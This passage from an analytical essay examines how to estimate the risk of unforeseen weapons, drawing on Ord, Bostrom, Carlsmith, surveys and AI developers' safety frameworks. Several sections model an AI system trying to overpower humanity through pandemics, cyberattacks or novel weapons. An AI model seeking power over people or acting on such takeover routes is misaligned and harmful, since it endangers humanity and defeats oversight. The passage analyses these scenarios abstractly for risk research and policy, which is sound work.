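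Nuclear power gives some idea of how far off such estimates can be. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) notes that some safety studies put the failure rate at one per million years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had run for a total of about 15,000 years by then. At that rate, the chance of even one serious accident would have been only 1.5 percent, but there have been several.

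*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports the most extreme case, in which a physicist, asked about the danger that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would destroy the Earth, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number. If there were one chance in a million that the reasoning was flawed and, given a flaw, one in a million that the collider would destroy the Earth, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰. That risk is still tiny, and the evidence from cosmic rays makes it smaller because it is a second, independent argument that a mistake in the theory of black holes would not affect.

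Allowing for flaws raises the estimate here because the starting numbers are so small that almost any alternative is higher. It can also lower an estimate, as when someone gets 65 percent from the base-rate formula but thinks the formula has only a 50 percent chance of being a sensible model. If they would otherwise say 10 percent, they end up at 37.5 percent.

For unforeseen weapons, the weakest term in the formula is P(C | F), the probability of the weapon if the reassuring argument fails. Suppose Carroll's argument implied a chance of 1 in a million that somebody will base a weapon on a new force. A reader who thinks the argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and who gives such a weapon a 5 percent chance in that case, gets a total of about 1 in 2,000. The reader can base the 1 percent on the track record of physics, but the 5 percent is a guess about something nobody has conceived,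 which is the same problem as putting a probability on the catch-all. The formula is still useful because it shows that physics cannot justify odds of a million to one unless physicists are extraordinarily unlikely to be mistaken.

### Two methods from astronomy

Astronomers have tried to measure this kind of error from disagreements in their data. Suppose one telescope gives a value of +1 and another gives −1, each with an uncertainty of 0.5. The ordinary method combines them into a value of 0 with a smaller uncertainty, about 0.35, even though 0 is outside both telescopes' error ranges. The disagreement is more probably due to a problem that nobody has noticed.

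Hatfield compared two ways of dealing with this. Press (1996) treats each measurement as either right or completely wrong, with the wrong ones containing no information. The probability of being right is unknown, and the data help to estimate it. Bernal and Peacock (2018) instead assume that every measurement is somewhat off and that its stated uncertainty may be too small. Press's method is better suited to mistakes of kind, such as detecting a different particle from the one intended, and Bernal and Peacock's to mistakes of degree.

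Hatfield tried both methods on three problems in physics. They typically doubled the uncertainty around the central estimate and raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. The two usually differed by only about a factor of ten, which he found comforting given how hard it is to estimate such small probabilities.

One of his problems is a rare case where the answer later became known. He asked how much laser energy it would take for a fusion reaction to release more energy than the laser put in. For illustration he assumed an estimate of 10 megajoules, close to what experts then believed. The ordinary method gave a 90 percent range of 9 to 12 megajoules, Press's method gave 7 to 33, and Bernal and Peacock's gave 4 to 73. In December 2022, a few months after the date on his paper, the National Ignition Facility in California did it with about 2 megajoules. That was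 almost exactly the lowest value he had allowed and below all three ranges, though the two methods designed for unknown errors came closer than the ordinary one.

A single miss with an invented starting estimate does not discredit the methods. But both work by comparing several independent measurements of the same quantity, and nobody has measured the number of undiscovered weapons. A forecaster could treat physics, historical base rates and expert opinion as three rough measurements, each of which might be completely wrong. But these would not be very independent, because the experts know the physics and the history.

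### Bostrom's urn

Many discussions of dangerous inventions use Nick Bostrom's image of creativity as pulling balls out of a giant urn. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe describe each ball as an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls pulled out so far have been beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

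In a 2019 paper, Bostrom called the idea that the urn contains such balls the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He had in mind much stronger policing and much stronger cooperation between countries, since at present a few people would misuse almost any weapon and nobody could reliably stop them. He asked readers to imagine that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. They happened to be difficult to make, but nobody knew that before doing the research.

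If one ball in 10,000 in the urn is black and people draw at random, they have an even chance of drawing a black one within about 7,000 draws, and they are practically certain to draw one if they go on long enough. But this follows only if the urn contains black balls, and the metaphor is no evidence that it does. Seven thousand draws without a black ball would count somewhat against a proportion of one in 10,000 and hardly at all against one in a million.

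The urn is also a misleading model of research in some ways. Scientists do not draw blindly. Biologists warned that mirror bacteria might be a black ball years before anyone could make them, and most of their colleagues now agree not to make them. A ball's colour can also depend on what has already been drawn, since a new germ is less dangerous to people who already have an effective vaccine. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for this, because his black balls are fatal only to a civilisation that has failed to prepare.

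Not all of these corrections lower the estimated danger. An AI system that wanted a weapon would search for black balls on purpose. A civilisation that drew ten times faster would have less time to examine each ball. The bombing of Hiroshima came more than six years after the discovery of fission. At ten times the speed, that gap would have been about eight months, although factories might not have kept up.

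### What survivors cannot observe

The record of past inventions can't include a weapon that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks at the record will therefore find that no invention has yet destroyed humanity. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly humanity's survival suggests that past risk was low. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, someone thinks the past century was equally likely to have been safe or to have carried a 90 percent chance of extinction. Ordinary updating on survival raises the probability that the century was safe from 50 to 91 percent. Someone who thinks that observers were bound to find themselves alive would stay at 50 percent.

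The first answer seems more natural for a person born in 1920, who lived through the century and could easily have died in it. It is less obviously right for someone born in 2000, who would never have existed if the century had gone badly. It would be strange for the two to have to draw different conclusions from the same history, which is one reason the dispute continues.

The gap has little effect on k in the base-rate formula, because most unforeseen weapons would leave survivors to record them, as the atomic bomb did. It matters more for the chance that a weapon, once it arrives, ends civilisation, and for estimates like Freitas-Groff's that start from a record of no extinctions. He briefly mentions the effect as a reason to be careful when comparing AI with other threats. Near misses and disasters that came nowhere near causing extinction can provide evidence that isn't filtered by survival.

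### Ranges, or no number at all

Since reasonable choices lead to such different answers, some philosophers think a person should not settle on a single probability. The alternative is an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities that includes every value the evidence allows. This differs from ordinary doubt about a number because the range may not contain a correct value that a better analyst could find.

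A range can still guide decisions. Suppose someone accepts any k from 0 to 3 and thinks that between 1 and 10 percent of unforeseen weapons would cause a global catastrophe. By the base-rate formula, the chance of such a catastrophe in the next 100 research-equivalent years is then between 0.5 and 28 percent. A precaution that would save 1,000 times its cost if the catastrophe came is worth buying at any probability above 0.1 percent, so it is worth buying across the whole range. One that would save only 20 times its cost is worth buying only above 5 percent, which falls inside the range, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to buy it.

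DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, goes much further. He considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. To prefer one action to another on those grounds, he argues, they need a reason to expect that its total consequences are better. But many of those consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people understand the others only in rough outline. He concludes that such people have no justification, on those grounds alone, for preferring any action to any other. (They may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.)

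DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall doesn't justify assuming that the two are equally likely and cancel out. Discovering one new consequence should also change what someone expects of those still undiscovered, so they would no longer be expected to cancel out. In an earlier essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he replaces the usual expected value with a range that covers all plausible estimates of the unknown consequences. If neither of two actions comes out better under every one of these estimates, he recommends suspending judgment about which is better.

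Several critics object that people always have to choose something. DiGiovanni accepts this, but says that being forced to choose does not create a reason to prefer one option. Another critic points out that everyday choices also have unknown consequences, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about whether to lock the door. DiGiovanni replies that everyday judgments can draw on a good understanding of how things work and a record of success in similar cases, while judgments about plans for the whole future can draw on neither.

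His argument is much weaker against a claim about whether a certain kind of weapon will appear this century, because such a claim does not require adding up all the consequences of something. Forecasters could also check it as the years pass. But here too, nobody has the two supports he asks for: an understanding of how undiscovered effects are distributed, and a record of successfully predicting how many will turn up. Anyone who gave a probability of 17 percent would find it hard to explain why it should not be 7 or 40.

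Refusing to give any number leaves governments to decide what to spend without one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the American space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because there is nothing better. It is right that the decision has to be made this way, but the probabilities are still imprecise, and an honest adviser could give a government the whole range.

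DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where important surprises were rare and in fields where they were common, to see which methods stay accurate as surprises become more frequent. For weapons, researchers could apply the base-rate formula at 1900, 1925 and 1950, using only what people knew at each date, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. Because so few unforeseen weapons are on record, this test could expose a badly overconfident method, but it could not establish whether a method that did well was good or just lucky.

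## How much weight risk estimates give to unforeseen weapons

Few estimates of catastrophic risk include a separate figure for unforeseen dangers. The best-known one that does is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen human-caused danger will bring about an existential catastrophe within 100 years. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, either by killing everyone or by causing a collapse or dystopia that people never escape.

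### Ord's 1 in 30

The figure comes from a table of Ord's best guesses, whose main entries are these:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
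| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Unforeseen dangers make up about a fifth of the total risk, and Ord thinks they are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But this isn't an estimate for unforeseen weapons, because the category includes accidents with new technology that nobody meant as a weapon, and it presumably excludes weapons that a hostile AI system would invent, which belong in the first row.

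In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said the number should not be much lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to predict what now look like the greatest risks. He found it harder to say why it should not be higher. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested one reason might be that a century is a short time, and Ord thought that could be right. He added that people may get better at managing all such dangers within the century.

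Ord's historical reason seems to support a share larger than a fifth. A forecaster in 1920 who left out nuclear weapons would have missed most of the existential risk of the next hundred years. Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, gave a reason for a smaller share. The rows for AI, pandemics and nuclear war already cover computing, the life sciences and physics, so few other fields could produce a surprise.

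Wiblin's argument depends on how broad the risk categories are. When Ord's book came out, hardly any specialists had noticed the danger of mirror bacteria. A disaster caused by them could count as an engineered pandemic or as an unforeseen danger. If "engineered pandemics" covers every harmful organism that anyone might make, that category already includes some unforeseen weapons, and the estimate for the catch-all category should be smaller.

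Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural disasters could be, including disasters nobody has thought of. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower. Human-made dangers have no such record, because most of the technology behind them is less than a century old.

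### Criticism of Ord's figures

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird was surprised by how high Ord's estimates for unforeseen and "other" dangers were compared with the rest, although he had no firm view of what they should be. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put unforeseen dangers between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. Aird doubted that Ord could be that precise, and thought people might still be unsure of the order of magnitude even after years of research. His doubt seems justified, since reasonable choices in the base-rate formula gave answers from 0.5 to 28 percent for a similar question.

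Other critics think Ord greatly overestimated the two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics. They argue, for example, that to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost every isolated community, and that its makers could not be confident of this without large tests that would attract attention.

Accepting this criticism could increase the share of total risk that comes from unforeseen dangers. If AI and engineered pandemics were each ten times less dangerous than Ord thinks and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 7 percent, and unforeseen dangers would make up nearly half of it. But the estimate for unforeseen dangers should probably fall too, since the makers of an unforeseen weapon would face some of the same obstacles.

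The highest estimates in a ranking like Ord's are also likely to be too high. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is only about 1 in 1,000, so the highest will almost certainly be 1 in 100. Nobody has estimated the unforeseen dangers one by one, so this kind of error cannot put one of them at the top of the ranking. But someone who sets the catch-all estimate for unforeseen dangers by comparing it with inflated estimates will inflate it too.

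Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. None of the four estimates had changed much. He did not discuss his estimate for unforeseen dangers.

### Estimates by other people

Five years before Ord's book, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, listed "unknown consequences" as one of twelve dangers, separate from AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. They called their probabilities "placeholder estimates" and planned to improve them. They left out dangers that people could do nothing useful about, such as a gamma-ray burst from a nearby star. Since they kept unknown consequences, they must have thought that people can prepare for some dangers without knowing what those dangers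 are.

AI researchers have given a fairly large share of the probability to dangers that are not on the usual list. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five explanations was: three kinds of takeover by AI systems, war, and misuse. A catch-all, "other scenarios", got a median of 20 percent and a mean of 25 percent, more than any of the five.

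If we apply the 20 percent to Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI, the other scenarios account for 2 percentage points. Unforeseen weapons can be only part of that, because some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and a few of these were variations on the five listed ones. A scenario can also be unfamiliar without involving a weapon, for instance if people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they no longer control anything important.

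The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also disagreed so much that every scenario got at least 70 percent from at least one respondent. Clarke and colleagues advise readers to treat the results cautiously.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the path to catastrophe into steps, including whether people will build AI systems that can plan and understand their situation, whether some of these will seek power in unintended ways, and whether this will permanently disempower humanity. It mentions several methods an AI system might use, such as hacking and designing a virus, but it does not add up separate risks for each method, so its estimate has no catch-all for unforeseen ones. Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5 percent by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10 percent. *A Review of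 the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in a similar series of claims.

The disempowerment step in Carlsmith's estimate does not specify how the AI systems would win. He notes elsewhere that such a system "may consider many options humans never would", so his estimate leaves room for unforeseen weapons. But nobody can tell from the final number how much of the risk comes from such weapons.

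More recent work has the same gap. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) sorts the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and uses them to make rough estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. This replaces the need for a complete list of weapons with the need for a complete list of ways to survive, and people can overlook some of those too.

A forum post called *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a much more exact figure. Its writer first reasoned to 42.22 percent, then weighed this against other considerations and lowered it to 17.42. The writer's previous estimate was lower still, but most of the increase came from a change in the method of weighing, and little came from new evidence. The estimate depends too much on the method to justify four digits.

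### What an unforeseen weapon adds

How much an unforeseen weapon adds to the danger depends on whether a superintelligence would need one. Let m be the chance that a superintelligence tries to overpower humanity, and k the chance that known routes, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack, would be enough for it to succeed. Let u be the chance that an unforeseen weapon succeeds where the known routes would fail. Then

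risk = m × (k + (1 − k) × u)

Unforeseen weapons contribute m × (1 − k) × u. The table shows the results for the made-up values m = 0.2 and u = 0.3.

| Chance that known routes suffice (k) | Risk from known routes | Added by unforeseen weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 0.6% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

People who think a superintelligence could easily win with an engineered disease can almost ignore unforeseen weapons, which add little to an already high risk. The weapons matter most to people who doubt that the known routes would work. In the last row, adding unforeseen weapons nearly quadruples the total.

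Sotos describes an extreme case of the first situation. If people already had a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. In his chart of dangers, "new inventions" are the only item that requires a superintelligence. But his argument holds only if the risk from people is very high. By Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is less than 10 percent, so a superintelligence could add much more.

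The formula also shows why we cannot tell from an estimate like Carlsmith's how much of the risk comes from unforeseen weapons. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a superintelligence that tries to take over has a 40 percent chance of success. That figure fits both k = 0.4 and u = 0, where unforeseen weapons add nothing, and k = 0.1 and u = 1/3, where they account for three-quarters of the risk, and the forecaster may never have considered which is right.

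Choosing u is also hard without knowing why the known routes would fail. If they fail because people have spare capacity everywhere and tightly control laboratories and computers, many unforeseen weapons would fail for the same reasons. Lowering u from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the unforeseen part in the last row from 5.4 percentage points to 0.9. But if the known routes fail only because people have prepared for each one separately, with a vaccine for one germ and a software fix for one flaw, u could stay high.

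A new weapon could also affect m. A superintelligence that had found a weapon that nobody could defend against would have more reason to attack. If that raised m from 0.2 to 0.3, the total in the last row would rise from 7.4 to 11.1 percent. The weapon would have caused the increase, but it would appear in the formula as a change in the system's motives.

### Misuse by states and small groups

The formula does not fit people who use AI to get a weapon, because they want different things and face different obstacles. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* distinguishes catastrophes caused by human decisions from takeovers by AI systems. The misuse it describes as most worrying in the near term involves bioweapons and cyberattacks, both known routes.

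A state with an unforeseen weapon would usually want to win a war or frighten a rival, and the threat of nuclear retaliation might still restrain it. If the state conquered the world, most people might survive. Ord would count the conquest as an existential catastrophe only if nobody could ever undo it, and an estimate of human extinction risk would leave it out. Two forecasters who agree about what the weapon would do could therefore give very different risk estimates.

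The risk from small groups depends on how many there are and on whether their chances of success are independent. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining and using an unforeseen weapon, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If every group relied on the same AI model, their chances would not be independent. In the extreme case, all the groups succeed if the model can invent the weapon and all fail if it cannot, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 however many groups there are.

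A group that wants to cause as much destruction as possible does not need a new weapon, and would probably choose a known one if an AI system helped it make one. Unforeseen weapons matter more if developers and governments succeed in blocking that help, because their safeguards would mostly cover weapons that somebody has already described.

### Counting the same weapon twice

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI combines a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than themselves this century with a 20 percent chance that, if they do, they will lose control of their future. The 20 percent covers every method the AI might use, and so does Carlsmith's estimate. Adding a few percentage points to either estimate for weapons that a superintelligence might invent would therefore count those weapons twice.

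A forecaster should add something for unforeseen weapons if the original estimate is a sum of specific attacks. Suppose the forecaster gives 3 percent to an AI system causing a pandemic, 2 percent to a cyberattack and 1 percent to a nuclear war that the system provokes. The total of 6 percent leaves out unforeseen weapons.

Many cases are harder to sort. Aird lists five things that Ord might mean by "unaligned AI", from systems that pursue their own aims to systems that obey a malicious owner. If a terrorist attacked with a new kind of organism invented by an obedient AI system, the attack could belong under AI, engineered pandemics or unforeseen dangers. Three specialists who each estimated one row of the table might all include this attack, or each might leave it to the others.

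### Defences nobody has thought of

A forecaster who includes unforeseen weapons should also include unforeseen defences. The COVID-19 vaccines are a mild example. According to Ord, experts expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one, and it had not been clear beforehand that this was possible. Researchers had worked on the methods for decades, so the surprise was mainly the speed.

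In the formula, better defences would lower both k and u. With m = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the risk from known routes alone is 10 percent, and unforeseen weapons with u = 0.3 raise it to 13 percent. If unforeseen defences then lower k to 0.4 and u to 0.2, the total falls to 10.4 percent, close to the original 10. With other guesses, the risk could stay large or fall below 10 percent, so a forecaster who adds only the weapons is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the defences will be too weak or too late.

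Some existing defences would work against biological weapons nobody has described, though not against other kinds of weapon. Ord is enthusiastic about filtering indoor air and killing germs with ultraviolet light, which would protect people from a wide range of airborne diseases, natural or engineered. Laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in waste water. An unrecognised sequence that kept becoming exponentially more common would be a warning of a new disease, possibly before anyone felt ill.

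Ord also argues that as more people become able to engineer diseases, the chance rises that one of them wants to cause a catastrophe. The same knowledge also lets more people develop tests and vaccines, and far more people want to prevent disease than to cause it. But the numbers alone do not show which side gains, because one successful attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone.

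### Whether an unnamed danger can justify costly action

In the interview, Koehler objected to Ord that if uncertainty is a reason to worry, people should worry most about things they have not even thought of, and the worrying would never end. Ord agreed that a danger needs some positive argument behind it. For AI, he pointed to how humans came to control the planet through their intelligence. Koehler also suggested that people may be unable to do anything about a danger they know nothing about.

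Some writers reply that if enough is at stake, even a tiny probability justifies action. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses this argument in Reflective Altruism's *The nontrivial probability gambit*. One of the bloggers he quotes supposes a 0.01 percent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. The expected number is then 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives.

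This reasoning is of little use for unnamed dangers because it supports opposite policies equally well. Stopping AI research might prevent an unforeseen weapon, but it might also prevent the discovery of a defence against some other weapon, and a tiny probability of that would be worth 10²⁸ lives too. Ord told the interviewers that the case for reducing existential risk can be made without arguing from such tiny probabilities.

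Narayanan and Kapoor reject even ordinary probabilities as a basis for policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are "unknown unknowns", and that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

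How precise the probabilities need to be depends on the decision. Suppose a government would accept a very expensive restriction on AI only if the risk of takeover were above 5 percent. If k is 0.9, the known routes alone bring the risk to 18 percent, so the government should accept the restriction whatever it thinks about unforeseen weapons. If k is 0.1, the risk is 2 percent from known routes alone and 7.4 percent with unforeseen weapons included, so the decision depends on u, which has the least evidence behind it.

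Cheaper precautions are easier to defend. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would reduce colds and flu even if nobody built a new weapon. Aird suggests that if Ord's figures are roughly right, people trying to reduce existential risk should put more effort into broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, which could help with dangers nobody has identified yet.

### Threats missing from developers' lists

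AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk not yet on its list.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A new danger had to meet several conditions to be added, including that OpenAI could measure it. This is a sensible rule for a testing programme, but it excludes unforeseen weapons, because nobody can write a test for a weapon that hasn't been described.

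Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering unforeseen weapons. Its 2025 version had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, for example by designing novel weapons. Anthropic now has a threshold specifically for novel chemical and biological weapons.

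A weapon can be novel in this sense without being strictly unforeseen. For example, people can already describe in outline a new poison that harms the body in a familiar way. The threshold would not cover a weapon that was neither chemical nor biological, however new it was.

Testing for novel weapons is also difficult, because the testers have to judge whether a design would work without building it. Experts can recognise a clever variation on something they know, but if a model proposed a weapon based on an effect that no expert believed in, they would probably mark the answer wrong. A physicist in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed Szilard's patent in the same way.

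Tests of general research ability avoid this problem. In 2025 both companies also had thresholds for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a model might also be able to make discoveries in other fields, so a developer could tighten security around it without naming a weapon. But such a threshold would also restrict models that are valuable for medicine and engineering, which gives competing companies a reason to set it too high.
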